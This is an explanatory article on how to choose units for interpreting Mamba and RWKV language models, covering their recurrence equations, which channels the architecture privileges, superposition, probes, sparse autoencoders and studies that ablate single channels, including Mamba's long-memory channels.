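# Single channels and learned features as units for interpreting Mamba and RWKV

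## What a channel is in Mamba and RWKV, and what a learned feature is

Mamba and RWKV are families of recurrent language models. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, after each one, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to compare each token with all earlier ones, so the computation this step requires grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent model instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it at every token, so each further token takes the same amount of computation. Peng, Alcaide and colleagues (2023), in *RWKV*, and Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, presented recurrent designs that performed about as well as transformers of similar size in their own tests.

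Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, and they need to choose a unit to study. The simplest candidate is the channel, which is one numbered coordinate of an activation vector, a list of numbers the model computes between input and prediction. The main alternative is the direction, a fixed weighted combination of many channels. Channels are a more attractive unit in Mamba and RWKV than in a transformer because much of the computation runs separately in each channel, to a degree that can be read from the equations.

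One structure is common to both families and to transformers. The model starts by looking up a vector of d numbers for the current token. Each layer then computes an output from this vector and adds it on:

z(t, ℓ) = z(t, ℓ−1) + o(t, ℓ)

The index t numbers the tokens and ℓ numbers the layers. The running vector z is the residual stream, and its d entries are the residual coordinates. After the last layer, a linear map turns z into scores for the next token. Layers only add to the stream, so each residual coordinate, such as coordinate 300, is the same running sum throughout the model.

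### One token through a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of blocks of identical shape. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) describes the block as a chain of equations, and this account follows their order.

The block first multiplies the residual vector by two weight matrices, each mapping d numbers to 2d. The recurrence runs on the first product, whose 2d entries are the inner channels. Each inner channel therefore starts as a weighted sum of all d residual coordinates. The second product becomes the gate.

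Next, a short convolution computes a weighted sum of each inner channel's values at the current token and the few tokens before it. Each channel c has its own weights. The sum then passes through SiLU, the function v / (1 + e^(−v)), which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones almost to zero. We call the result x(t,c).

Then comes the selective recurrence, the part that gives Mamba its memory:

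h(t,c) = exp(Δ(t,c) A(c)) h(t−1,c) + Δ(t,c) B(t) x(t,c)

y(t,c) = C(t) · h(t,c) + D(c) x(t,c)

The memory h(t,c) of one inner channel is a list of N numbers, and these N slots are the state dimensions. A(c) is a list of N negative numbers that training fixes once and for all, so exp(Δ(t,c) A(c)) is a list of N factors between 0 and 1, one per slot, by which the old contents shrink. The second term is the write: the update that the current token adds to the memory. B(t) spreads the write over the N slots, C(t) weights the slots when the block reads them out, and D(c) lets some of x(t,c) pass straight through without touching the memory at all. (Gu and Dao derive a slightly longer expression for the write, which includes the factor (exp(ΔA) − 1)/(ΔA). That factor tends to 1 as ΔA becomes small, which leaves the form above.)

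The step size Δ(t,c) controls how strongly the current token affects the channel's memory. A slot with A = −1 keeps about 90% of its old contents at Δ = 0.1, but only 5% at Δ = 3. A large Δ therefore overwrites most of the old contents with input from the current token, while a small Δ leaves them mostly unchanged. The slots of a single channel also lose their contents at different rates. Gu and Dao initialize A to −1, −2, −3 and so on across the slots, so at Δ = 0.1 the first slot keeps 90% and a sixteenth would keep 20%.

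Unrolling the recurrence makes the role of the channel plain. Apart from the D(c) term, the output in channel c is

y(t,c) = Σ over s ≤ t of weight(t,s,c) · x(s,c)

where the weight on an earlier token s depends on B(s), C(t), A(c) and the values of Δ in channel c from s up to t. Everything that comes out of channel c went in through channel c. The recurrence never carries a value from one inner channel to another.

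The channels affect one another through Δ, B and C. All inner channels share B(t) and C(t), which is why these have no index c. The block computes Δ, B and C from the whole vector x(t), so a change in channel 7 alters B(t), and therefore what channel 400 writes to its own memory. Other channels supply none of the content of channel 400, but they help set the weights with which it stores and retrieves that content. Gu and Dao argue that if a token should be ignored, every channel should ignore it, so their first version of Δ reduces the whole input to a single number and passes that number to all channels. They then replace the single number with a short list of numbers, which lets Δ differ more freely between channels, although each Δ(t,c) still depends on all of them.

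After the recurrence, the block multiplies y(t,c) by the gate g(t,c), again channel by channel. The gate is the SiLU of the second product computed at the start of the block. An output matrix then maps the 2d gated numbers to d numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. Through this matrix, every inner channel can contribute to every residual coordinate.

So the block mixes channels at its input and output, and keeps them separate for most of the steps in between. Most of the learned weights are in the projections that do the mixing. Gu and Dao count 6d² projection weights per block. For Mamba-130m, a small model with d = 768 and 24 blocks, that is about 85 million of its 130 million parameters, and the table of token vectors accounts for most of the rest.

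*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which groups the inner channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and gives each head a single decay factor per token. In the original Mamba, each head is one channel wide and has a separate decay factor for each slot. All channels in a Mamba-2 head forget at the same rate and share B and C, so the recurrence itself does not distinguish them. Mamba-2 also computes the decay, B and C from the residual stream at the beginning of the block, in parallel with the inner channels, so changing an inner channel no longer alters them at that token. Mamba-2 allows a much larger N and adds a normalization layer before the output projection, which, according to *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), addresses instabilities in training larger models.

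### One token through an RWKV layer

RWKV stands for receptance, weight (in the sense of a decay), key and value. Each layer has two blocks, time mixing and channel mixing, and each block adds its output to the residual stream. Time mixing holds the long-term memory, while channel mixing has no memory beyond the previous token.

Both RWKV blocks begin with the token shift, which blends each residual coordinate's present value with its value at the previous token. Training sets the proportion μ separately for each coordinate. At μ = 0.7, for example, the blend is 70% present value and 30% previous value. Three matrices then turn the blended vectors into receptance r, key k and value v.

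In version 4, the version of the 2023 paper, all three have as many entries as the residual stream, and the recurrence runs on each entry separately. For inner channel c the memory consists of two running sums:

num(t,c) = e^(−w(c)) num(t−1,c) + e^(k(t,c)) v(t,c)

den(t,c) = e^(−w(c)) den(t−1,c) + e^(k(t,c))

The output is essentially num divided by den, a weighted average of all the values in channel c so far. Recent tokens and tokens with a large key get more weight, and the current token gets a learned bonus u(c). The block then multiplies the average by the sigmoid of r(t,c), a number between 0 and 1, and an output matrix mixes the channels and returns the result to the stream.

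RWKV separates channels more strictly than Mamba does. Each channel c has a constant decay w(c), and tokens in that channel are weighted by its own key. Once the projections have produced k and v, no other channel affects channel c until the output matrix.

Later versions gave that up in exchange for a larger memory. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, split the channels into heads and replaced the vector memory with one matrix per head. In version 5 the update is

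S(t) = diag(w) S(t−1) + k(t)ᵀ v(t)

The entry in row i and column j of the memory matrix accumulates products of key channel i and value channel j, and row i decays at its own rate w(i). RWKV-6 keeps the formula but lets w depend on the input, as Mamba does with Δ. The block reads the memory by multiplying the receptance by the matrix, so the output for each value channel is a weighted sum of the entries in that channel's column.

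RWKV now closely resembles Mamba. A value channel with its column of slots corresponds to an inner channel with its state dimensions. The key spreads a write over the slots, as B does in Mamba, and the receptance corresponds to C. In both designs, each token's write to the whole memory is the outer product of a list of amounts across the channels and a pattern across the slots.

Version 7 changed the way the memory forgets. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, start from the complaint that decay is a blunt tool, because it fades whatever a row holds and cannot take out the one value stored under one particular key. Their update (which writes the matrix the other way round, with values as rows and keys as columns) is

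S(t) = S(t−1) [diag(w(t)) − κ(t)ᵀ (a(t) ⊙ κ(t))] + v(t)ᵀ k(t)

Here κ is a removal key of length 1, a is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much to remove, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If w and a are all ones and the writing key k equals κ, the bracket removes exactly what the memory holds under κ, and the update stores v in its place. Anything stored under a key at right angles to κ stays the same.

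The bracket is not a diagonal matrix, so the key channels no longer evolve separately, and what a row holds in one slot can move into other slots from one token to the next. But the bracket multiplies S from the right and is the same for every row, so the value channels stay separate, as in version 4. Each value channel's row depends only on its own past and its own new values. In version 7, each head's matrix is 64 by 64. At a width of 768, this gives twelve heads and 49,152 numbers of memory per layer, compared with 1,536 for version 4's two running sums.

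RWKV's other block, channel mixing, closely resembles the MLP (multilayer perceptron) in a transformer. It expands the token-shifted vector into a longer hidden vector, sets each negative entry to zero and squares the rest, and projects the result back to the width of the stream. The hidden vector is four times as wide as the stream in versions 4 and 7, and 3.5 times as wide in versions 5 and 6. Each hidden entry passes through its own nonlinear function, like a neuron in a transformer's MLP, and much interpretability work on transformers has studied those neurons. Versions 4 to 6 also multiply the output by a gate. Version 7 drops the gate, leaving a plain two-layer MLP.

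Mamba uses a single block both to move information between tokens and to transform it within a token. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) notes that Mamba has hardly a counterpart to MLP neurons, so it uses the activations after SiLU for comparison with a transformer's neurons. An RWKV study that reports on "neurons" and a Mamba study that reports on "channels" may therefore describe quite different parts of their models.

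### Three kinds of channel

The word "channel" on its own is ambiguous even within a single Mamba model, and the literature does not help much. Gu and Dao use the letter D for the number of channels on which the recurrence runs and, a few pages later, for the width of the stream, which is half as large. Some papers on pruning call a state dimension a channel. The sizes for two models that recur in the literature show how far apart the three kinds are:

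| | Mamba-130m | Mamba-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 24 | 64 |
| Residual coordinates | 768 | 2,560 |
| Inner channels in each block | 1,536 | 5,120 |
| State dimensions for each inner channel | 16 | 16 |
| Memory of one block, in numbers | 24,576 | 81,920 |

A residual coordinate persists through all the blocks, whereas an inner channel belongs to one block. Inner channel 300 of the third block and inner channel 300 of the twentieth have separate weights and share only their number. A state dimension belongs to one inner channel of one block, although writes to slot 5 of every inner channel in a block go through the same entry of B(t). Removing a residual coordinate from the model therefore affects every block. Removing an inner channel removes one recurrence and its sixteen slots, and removing a state dimension from a whole block removes one slot from each of its inner channels.

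### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A direction is a list of weights, one for each channel of an activation vector. The dot product d · z measures how far a vector z points along a direction d by multiplying each channel of z by its weight and adding up the products. A single channel is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. An activation vector has a short, fixed list of channels but unlimited possible directions, so choosing a direction requires a search.

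In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why the search may be necessary. They suppose that a network represents features of its input as directions, so that an activation vector is a sum s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …, where s₁ is the strength of the first feature and d₁ is its direction. "Feature" is hard to define. They consider defining it as any function of the input or as any property that a human can understand, but tentatively prefer to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.

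A channel is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. This can happen in two ways. The network may have enough channels for all its features but represent those features as directions that don't line up with the channels, so that each channel responds to many features. Or it may have more features than channels, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition and which makes polysemantic channels unavoidable. Superposition is possible because directions can be useful without being exactly at right angles. A space of n channels has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these angles aren't exact, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others seem slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of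 the time, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

Two channels and three features are enough to see it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tiny model tracks whether a text is in French, whether the current token is inside a quotation, and whether it is part of a date. It gives the three features directions at 120 degrees to each other:

- French: (1, 0)
- quotation: (−0.5, 0.87)
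- date: (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose one feature is active at a time, with strength 1, so that the two channels take the values listed. Channel 1 responds to all three features, and a reading of −0.5 could mean a quotation or a date. Channel 2 responds to two of them, with opposite signs. Neither channel represents a concept that a person would name. But the dot product of the activation vector with each feature's direction is 1 when that feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so each direction identifies its own feature.

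A probe can find such a direction for a given property. It is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labeled activations. A linear probe computes w · z + b and learns w and b so that the score is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The probes in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), for example, take the residual stream at one layer and return a single score. Because probes need labels, they can only test for properties that someone has thought to label. A successful probe also shows only that the property can be read from the activations, not that the model uses the direction.

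A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without labels. It is a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector z it computes

sᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · z + bᵢ)

ẑ = Σᵢ sᵢ dᵢ

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector eᵢ detects entry i, the direction dᵢ is what the entry contributes to the reconstruction ẑ, and sᵢ is the entry's activation. An entry, with its direction and its activation on each token, is a dictionary feature. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use the same vector for eᵢ and dᵢ, whereas Wang and colleagues learn the two separately. Training minimizes

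‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ |sᵢ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes activations, and λ sets their relative weight. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every dᵢ at length 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

Suppose such an SAE has the three directions of the example, with eᵢ = dᵢ and bᵢ = 0. When the text is in French and neither of the other features is present, z = (1, 0). The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, which removes the interference, and the SAE returns activations 1, 0, 0 and a perfect reconstruction. The sparsity term explains why training would favour these directions over the raw channels. A dictionary made of the two channels and their negatives also reconstructs all three vectors perfectly, but it needs two activations, 0.5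 and 0.87, for either a quotation or a date. Its total activation averages 1.24 over the three cases, against 1 for the dictionary of features.

The method works less well in this example when several features are active at once. If French and quotation are both active, z = (0.5, 0.87). The SAE identifies the right two features but gives each an activation of 0.5, so the reconstruction is half the size it should be. If all three features are active, the channels are (0, 0), the same as when none are, so no method that uses only z can distinguish the two cases. Even when only one feature is active, the penalty makes the SAE underestimate its strength. For a feature of strength 1, the activation that minimizes the loss is 1 − λ/2.

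Nobody knows the true directions in a trained model, unlike in the example, where they were made up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the network's unknown features from the dictionary features that the SAE learns, and they aim for every network feature to have a dictionary feature close to it. A low loss shows that a few dictionary features at a time are enough to rebuild the activations, but it doesn't establish that this aim has been met. Experiments have to test whether the dictionary features mean anything, or mean more than the channels do.

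## Which channels the architecture singles out

An architecture's equations alone determine whether its single coordinates have any special standing. The test is to rotate an activation vector z by an orthogonal matrix R, which changes directions but preserves lengths and angles, and to change the neighbouring matrices to compensate. If a matrix U produces z and a matrix W multiplies it, replacing U with RU and W with WRᵀ leaves the model's output unchanged, because RᵀR is the identity and so WRᵀRU equals WU. Each coordinate of the rotated vector is a mixture of the old ones. If the architecture allows such a rotation for every R, its coordinates are one arbitrary choice of axes among many. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis non-privileged. Their example is word embeddings, where researchers study directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman", and have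 no reason to ask what coordinate 300 means.

The test fails when a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical lemma showing that few invertible matrices give the same result whether they are applied before or after such a function. For ReLU, they are the matrices that reorder the channels and rescale them by positive factors. For SiLU, the function in Mamba's blocks, they are only the matrices that reorder the channels.

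*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports a test of this on a small image classifier. The researchers transformed the input to one layer's activation function, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. As the theory predicts, the later layers could compensate for a reordering with positive rescaling but not for a random rotation.

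### Mamba's residual stream

Mamba's residual stream comes close to passing the test. The token table and the output projections write to it, and the input projections and the final scoring map read it. All of these are matrices and can absorb a rotation. The only other operation involved is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation preserves length, so it does not affect the division. The gain treats coordinates separately, but a matrix W immediately follows it. Multiplying the columns of W by the gains and setting the gains to 1 gives an equivalent model whose matrices can absorb any rotation.

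*LightMamba* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this to Mamba-2 in order to quantize the model, which means storing its numbers in a few bits each. A few very large entries in an activation vector make coarse rounding inaccurate, and a rotation spreads them over many coordinates. The method moves the gain into the input projection and folds the stream's rotations into the token table, the projections and the scoring map, so rotating the stream adds no computation when the model runs.

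The gain is still a reason to say "close to". *Astro* (2026) points out that putting a rotation into RMSNorm itself would turn its list of gains into a full matrix. For Mamba-130m, that would mean 589,824 numbers per norm instead of 768. Each residual coordinate therefore has its own gain during training, even though the gains can be folded into other weights afterwards without changing what the model computes.

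### Inner channels in Mamba and Mamba-2

Inside the block, each operation restricts which inner channels a rotation may mix:

| Operation | Channels that a rotation may mix |
|---|---|
| Input and output projections | any |
| Short convolution | channels with identical filters |
| SiLU | none |
| Recurrence in Mamba | channels with the same decays and step size at every token |
| Recurrence in Mamba-2 | any within one head |
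| Gate | none |

In the original Mamba, the convolution, the recurrence and the gate each give the inner channels a privileged basis. The projections do not, because they are ordinary matrices and can absorb a rotation. The convolution and the recurrence multiply each channel by its own coefficients. A rotation commutes with this multiplication only if the channels it mixes have identical coefficients, which trained channels would almost never have. The gate multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and rotating both vectors first generally gives a different result from rotating their product.

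Dao and Gu rely on the same property when they split a block between two GPUs. Each GPU takes half of the inner channels and runs the convolution, the recurrence and the gate on that half alone. If a rotation mixed the two halves, neither GPU could run these steps by itself. In the original Mamba, the GPUs must exchange data to compute Δ, B and C, and again to add up their contributions to the residual stream. Mamba-2 needs only the second exchange.

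Mamba-2 relaxes the recurrence. Collect the memory of one head in a matrix H with a column for each channel. All the channels share the decay factor α(t), the step size and B(t), so the update is

H(t) = α(t) H(t−1) + Δ(t) B(t) x(t)ᵀ

Multiply both sides on the right by Rᵀ, and since α(t) is a single number, the result is

H(t)Rᵀ = α(t) H(t−1)Rᵀ + Δ(t) B(t) (R x(t))ᵀ

This is the same recurrence with the memory and input rotated. Wei and colleagues write that Mamba-2's recurrence "cannot be rotated", because a rotation does not commute with entry-by-entry multiplication. That argument is sound when the factors differ, so it rules out rotations that mix heads with different decays. It does not apply within a head, because every entry there is multiplied by the same factor.

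The exception is of little use for rotating a whole Mamba-2 block, because neither the SiLU before the recurrence nor the gate after it can absorb a rotation. The output projection has the same problem. Wei and colleagues, and *MambaQuant* (2025) for the Mamba family more generally, fold the inverse rotation into the output matrix but have to compute the rotation itself each time the model runs.

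The same test applies to state dimensions. If all the slots of a channel decay at the same rate, rotating them, with B and C rotated to match, leaves the readout C · h unchanged. In the original Mamba the slots decay at different rates, so the recurrence singles out each one. Mamba-2 gives them the same decay rate, so any singling out comes from other operations, such as the SiLU that Dao and Gu apply to B and C by default.

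Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, go further in the same direction. Their recurrence adds part of the previous token's write to the current one:

H(t) = α(t) H(t−1) + β(t) B(t−1) x(t−1)ᵀ + γ(t) B(t) x(t)ᵀ

Mamba-3 reports that its recurrence, with learned biases on B and C, can replace the short convolution. All channels in a head share the recurrence's coefficients α, β and γ, so a rotation of those channels passes through, whereas the short convolution blocked it. Mamba-3 also rotates pairs of slots by angles that depend on the input. Information written to one slot can therefore move into its partner, so the architecture singles out pairs of slots, whereas the original Mamba singles out individual slots. The gate still acts on each inner channel separately. A variant with several inputs and outputs per channel also restores some per-channel treatment before the recurrence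 by scaling each channel with its own learned coefficients.

### RWKV singles out residual coordinates as well

RWKV differs from Mamba most clearly in its residual stream. *HART* (2026), which builds on RWKV-7, describes the order of operations: first LayerNorm, then the token shift, then the matrices. For the receptance this gives

r(t) = W (μ ⊙ x(t) + (1 − μ) ⊙ x(t−1))

where x is the normalized residual vector and μ holds one coefficient per coordinate. A norm's gain can disappear into the next matrix, but μ cannot. The current token needs the columns of W multiplied by μ and the previous token needs them multiplied by 1 − μ, so absorbing the token shift would take two matrices where RWKV has one. A rotation that stays within the architecture can mix two residual coordinates only if they have the same μ.

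A rotation of the residual stream can mix two coordinates only if their coefficients match in every layer, because all layers share the stream. In RWKV version 4, Peng and colleagues use five sets of coefficients per layer, three in time mixing and two in channel mixing. Their smallest model has 12 layers, so two coordinates would have to match in 60 coefficients before a rotation could mix them. Version 6 lets the coefficients depend on the input, as *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) notes, but still sets them separately for each coordinate.

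Version 4 singles out residual coordinates a second time when it writes to the stream. Its channel-mixing gate, unlike the one in time mixing, comes after the output matrix, so each entry of the gate scales what the block adds to one residual coordinate. LayerNorm has a weaker effect. It subtracts the average of all entries, which singles out the direction with equal weights on every coordinate but favours no individual coordinate. (Its gains, like those of RMSNorm, can move into the following matrix.)

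RWKV's inner channels fail the test for much the same reasons as Mamba's. In version 4, each channel has its own decay, and the exponential and the sigmoid act on each entry separately. From version 5 on, the value channels within a head decay in the same way, so a rotation among them passes through the memory as it does in Mamba-2, but the key channels still have separate decays. *RWKVQuant* (2025) lists the token shift, the sigmoid and the exponential as the operations that stop engineers from folding rotations into RWKV's weights. Applying QuaRot, a rotation method designed for transformers, to RWKV-7 increased the arithmetic by more than 99%.

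### A direction that changes in memory

Separate decays have a consequence that SiLU and gates do not: they change a stored direction as time passes. Suppose two inner channels hold one number each, and that the first keeps 0.9 of its contents at every step and the second 0.5. No new input arrives. An input of (1, 0) becomes (0.9, 0), then (0.81, 0), then (0.729, 0). It shrinks but still points along the first axis. An input of (1, 1) becomes

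(0.9³, 0.5³) = (0.729, 0.125)

after three steps. The cosine of the angle between this vector and the original is

(0.729 + 0.125) / (√2 × √(0.729² + 0.125²)) ≈ 0.82

which corresponds to a turn of about 35 degrees. After ten steps the second channel is almost empty and the vector lies practically on the first axis.

This turning matters to anyone who reads the memory along a fixed direction. At first the input (1, 1) has no component along (1, −1), so a feature stored in that direction would look absent. Three steps later, measured with unit vectors, the component along (1, −1) is 0.43, compared with 0.60 along (1, 1). Two features that began at right angles now interfere. In the original Mamba the decays also depend on the input, so the amount of turning depends on the tokens in between.

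The example gives less reason to favour single channels when decay rates are similar. With decays of 0.9 and 0.88, the cosine between a feature's original direction and its direction after three steps is still above 0.999, so a model could store a feature in a mixture of many such channels and preserve its direction well. Channels in the same Mamba-2 head decay at exactly the same rate, so a mixture of them keeps its direction however long it stays in memory. Even if the direction changes, the information need not be lost, because later computations could use different weights for older inputs.

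### Why a privileged basis is not enough

An operation that acts on each channel separately makes features more likely to align with channels during training. Elhage and colleagues argue that asking whether a single neuron is interpretable makes sense only in a privileged basis, but that features often don't align even with such a basis. The main reason is superposition. In the French, quotation and date example, placing a SiLU after the two channels would privilege them, but the three features would still have to share two channels.

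*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures how activations align with a privileged basis after training. The activations may cluster around the basis vectors, avoid them, or show no relation to them. The paper's results suggest that the choice of activation function influences where they cluster.

Quantization results give weak evidence that large activations in Mamba-2 align with individual channels. When Wei and colleagues rounded the activations entering the output projection of a 2.7-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, plain rounding gave an error of 19.5, compared with 13.1 for their rotation-based method. A rotation would have made no difference if the activations had been spread evenly over all directions, so the large values lie along the coordinate axes more than chance would produce. They also appear in different channels for different tokens, whereas in transformers they stay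 in the same few. These results don't show what the channels represent, and a channel with large values can be just as polysemantic as one with small values.

A privileged basis does not lead every model to the same channels. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that a network's basis matters, but that reaching a given accuracy does not require a unique basis. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found almost no matches between Mamba's raw channels and a transformer's neurons.

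The optimizer can also make some coordinates unusual, even when the architecture treats them almost alike. Adam, which Peng and colleagues used to train RWKV-4, scales each weight's step using only that weight's recent gradients. A rotation mixes the weights and changes those scales, so a rotated model would take different training steps even though it starts out computing the same function. Some of Mamba's residual coordinates could therefore become unusual during training, even though the finished model can be rotated without changing the function it computes.

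## Studies that read or remove single channels

Researchers were looking for meaning in single channels of recurrent language models years before Mamba and RWKV. The best-known studies used the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose memory is a vector c that changes at each token by

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old contents to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the new contents g to add. Each entry of c, called a cell, has its own gate values, much as each inner channel of Mamba has its own decay. LSTM cells are less separate than Mamba's channels, though, because every gate and every entry of g depends on the outputs of all the cells at the previous token.

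### Single cells in older recurrent networks

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured the text by the value of individual cells. One cell started high on each new line and fell with every character, effectively counting line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one grew stronger as indentation deepened. The quotation cell tracked passages of about 230 characters, although training had backpropagated errors through at most 100 characters.

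The paper presents these cells as examples, without explaining how they were chosen or how many cells showed nothing recognizable. Karpathy informally estimated elsewhere that about 5% of cells were interpretable. The researchers also did not remove a cell to see whether the network got worse at, for example, closing quotations.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, then fitted linear classifiers to its final memory vector. For text classification they used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of each weight and so drives most weights to zero. When they inspected what each unit contributed, they found one whose values on IMDB film reviews formed two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold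 on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

The full classifier could use any direction in the memory vector, yet it gained only 0.58 percentage points over a single channel. This is strong evidence that a recurrent model can put a high-level property almost entirely into one channel. It is weaker evidence that models usually do so, because this model was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is probably very useful for predicting what comes next. On two other benchmarks, for subjectivity and opinion polarity, even the full vector had no noticeable advantage over earlier unsupervised methods.

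Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the model generated text. Fixing it at +1 produced positive reviews and −1 produced negative ones, although the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. A unit that tracks one property this closely may be unusual. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) describes the relation between hidden units and words as many-to-many, which makes it hard to say what any one unit stores.

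### Correlation, damage and exclusivity

Single-channel studies can support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that a channel correlates with a property, as the quotation cell does. The second is that removing the channel damages a behaviour, which would show that the model relies on it. The third and strongest is that the channel does nothing else. Radford and colleagues went beyond correlation by showing that fixing the sentiment unit's value changed the output, but they didn't measure what else changed in the text.

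A correlation alone, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the channel. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) points out that even a prominent project to automatically explain transformer neurons claimed to explain only correlations, not mechanisms.

Researchers often label a channel by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking what they have in common. This method cannot establish that the channel does only one thing, because it leaves out every weaker response. In the French, quotation and date example, channel 1 responds to all three features, but its strongest activations would all come from French text. Setting the channel to zero would reduce the measured strength of French from 1 to 0, and that of a quotation or a date from 1 to 0.75. A test on French alone would show only the first effect, so it would seem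 to confirm the label.

A test of exclusivity therefore also has to measure other behaviours. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) does this for neurons in a transformer that solves Sudoku-style puzzles. Each of 1,000 held-out boards had two squares with only one possible digit each. The researchers replaced the activations of the neurons tied to one of these squares with their averages. The score of the correct digit fell by 11.4 in that square and rose by 0.66 in the other. The neurons don't serve both squares, but they could have roles that the test did not cover. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the weights of a single transformer neuron into several parts, each governing a different subset of the neuron's behaviour.

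When removing a channel causes no damage, the result is also hard to interpret, because other channels may hold the same information. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that zeroing hundreds of coordinates of a representation often left the error rate unchanged. In one test on Spanish gender, the error rate was 1% after zeroing 50 selected coordinates and 49% after shifting the values of the same 50. Removing channels in groups would address some of this redundancy, but according to *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), finding the right group requires trying all possible combinations. One block of Mamba-2.8b has 5,120 inner channels, which form about 13 million pairs.

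### Mamba channels that keep early tokens

The most detailed study of this kind on Mamba examines how long channels retain information, not which concepts they represent. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) investigated why Mamba models recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, advantages that psychologists call primacy and recency. They mainly used Falcon Mamba 7B and repeated their main experiments on Mamba 1.4B, a smaller model of the same design.

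The model read a list of short statements, such as "Mike likes Todd. Henry likes Victor.", and then the start of one of them, "Mike likes". It was correct if its top prediction was "Todd". Each list had between 8 and 128 statements. Every name and verb was a single token, and no name occurred twice in a list. Accuracy at each position was an average over 50 lists. It was higher for statements near the start and end of the list than for those in the middle, and the dip in the middle was deeper when all the statements used the same verb.

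To find channels that might hold the first statement, the researchers computed how much of a channel's earliest contents would survive to the end of the list. For slot j of inner channel c, this is the product of the decay factors

M(c,j) = Π from t = 2 to T of exp(Δ(t,c) A(c,j))

where T is the last token before the query. A channel counted as long-term memory if M was at least 0.7 in more than 70% of its slots, which means at least 12 slots out of 16. The rule is demanding. A list of eight statements has about 32 tokens, so a slot passes only if its decay factor averages about 0.989 per token. (Karpathy and colleagues had found LSTM cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9 and called them nearly perfect integrators, but a constant factor of 0.9 would leave less than 4% after 31 steps.)

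The channels that passed were concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17 of Falcon Mamba. The researchers took the three layers with the most such channels and set those channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement. This is more targeted than deleting a channel because, under the recurrence, a zero factor at token t erases everything written before t but keeps the write at t and lets the channel work normally afterwards. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels.

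Recall of the first statement dropped sharply after the targeted intervention but stayed largely intact after the random one. The drop also appeared with lists of 16 and 32 statements and with several other pairs of thresholds. The paper shows the effects in graphs, but its text doesn't give their size or the number of selected channels, so it is hard to tell how many channels "a sparse subset" means.

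The result supports the claim that the model needs these channels, taken together, to recall the first statement. A model could instead carry the statement forward by copying it repeatedly between faster-decaying channels. But the random control is weak, because most random channels would have lost the first statement by the end of the list anyway, so erasing it from them early should change little. A better comparison would use channels in other layers with equally long memory.

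The experiment is weaker evidence that the channels serve only early tokens. Airlangga and colleagues write that disrupting the channels selectively impairs recall of early inputs and preserves short-term memory. However, they intervene at the first statement, before the model has processed the later ones, so later statements could be stored in the same channels and remain intact. Testing this would require erasing the channels' contents at later positions too.

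The selection rule also doesn't identify what a channel stores, because it uses only decay factors. The researchers intervened on whole groups of channels, so "Todd" and "Victor" could be stored as different directions across the same group, with no channel devoted to either name. It makes sense to assign a retention time to a single inner channel in Mamba, because the architecture gives each one its own step size. Identifying which name is remembered may still require a direction across channels.

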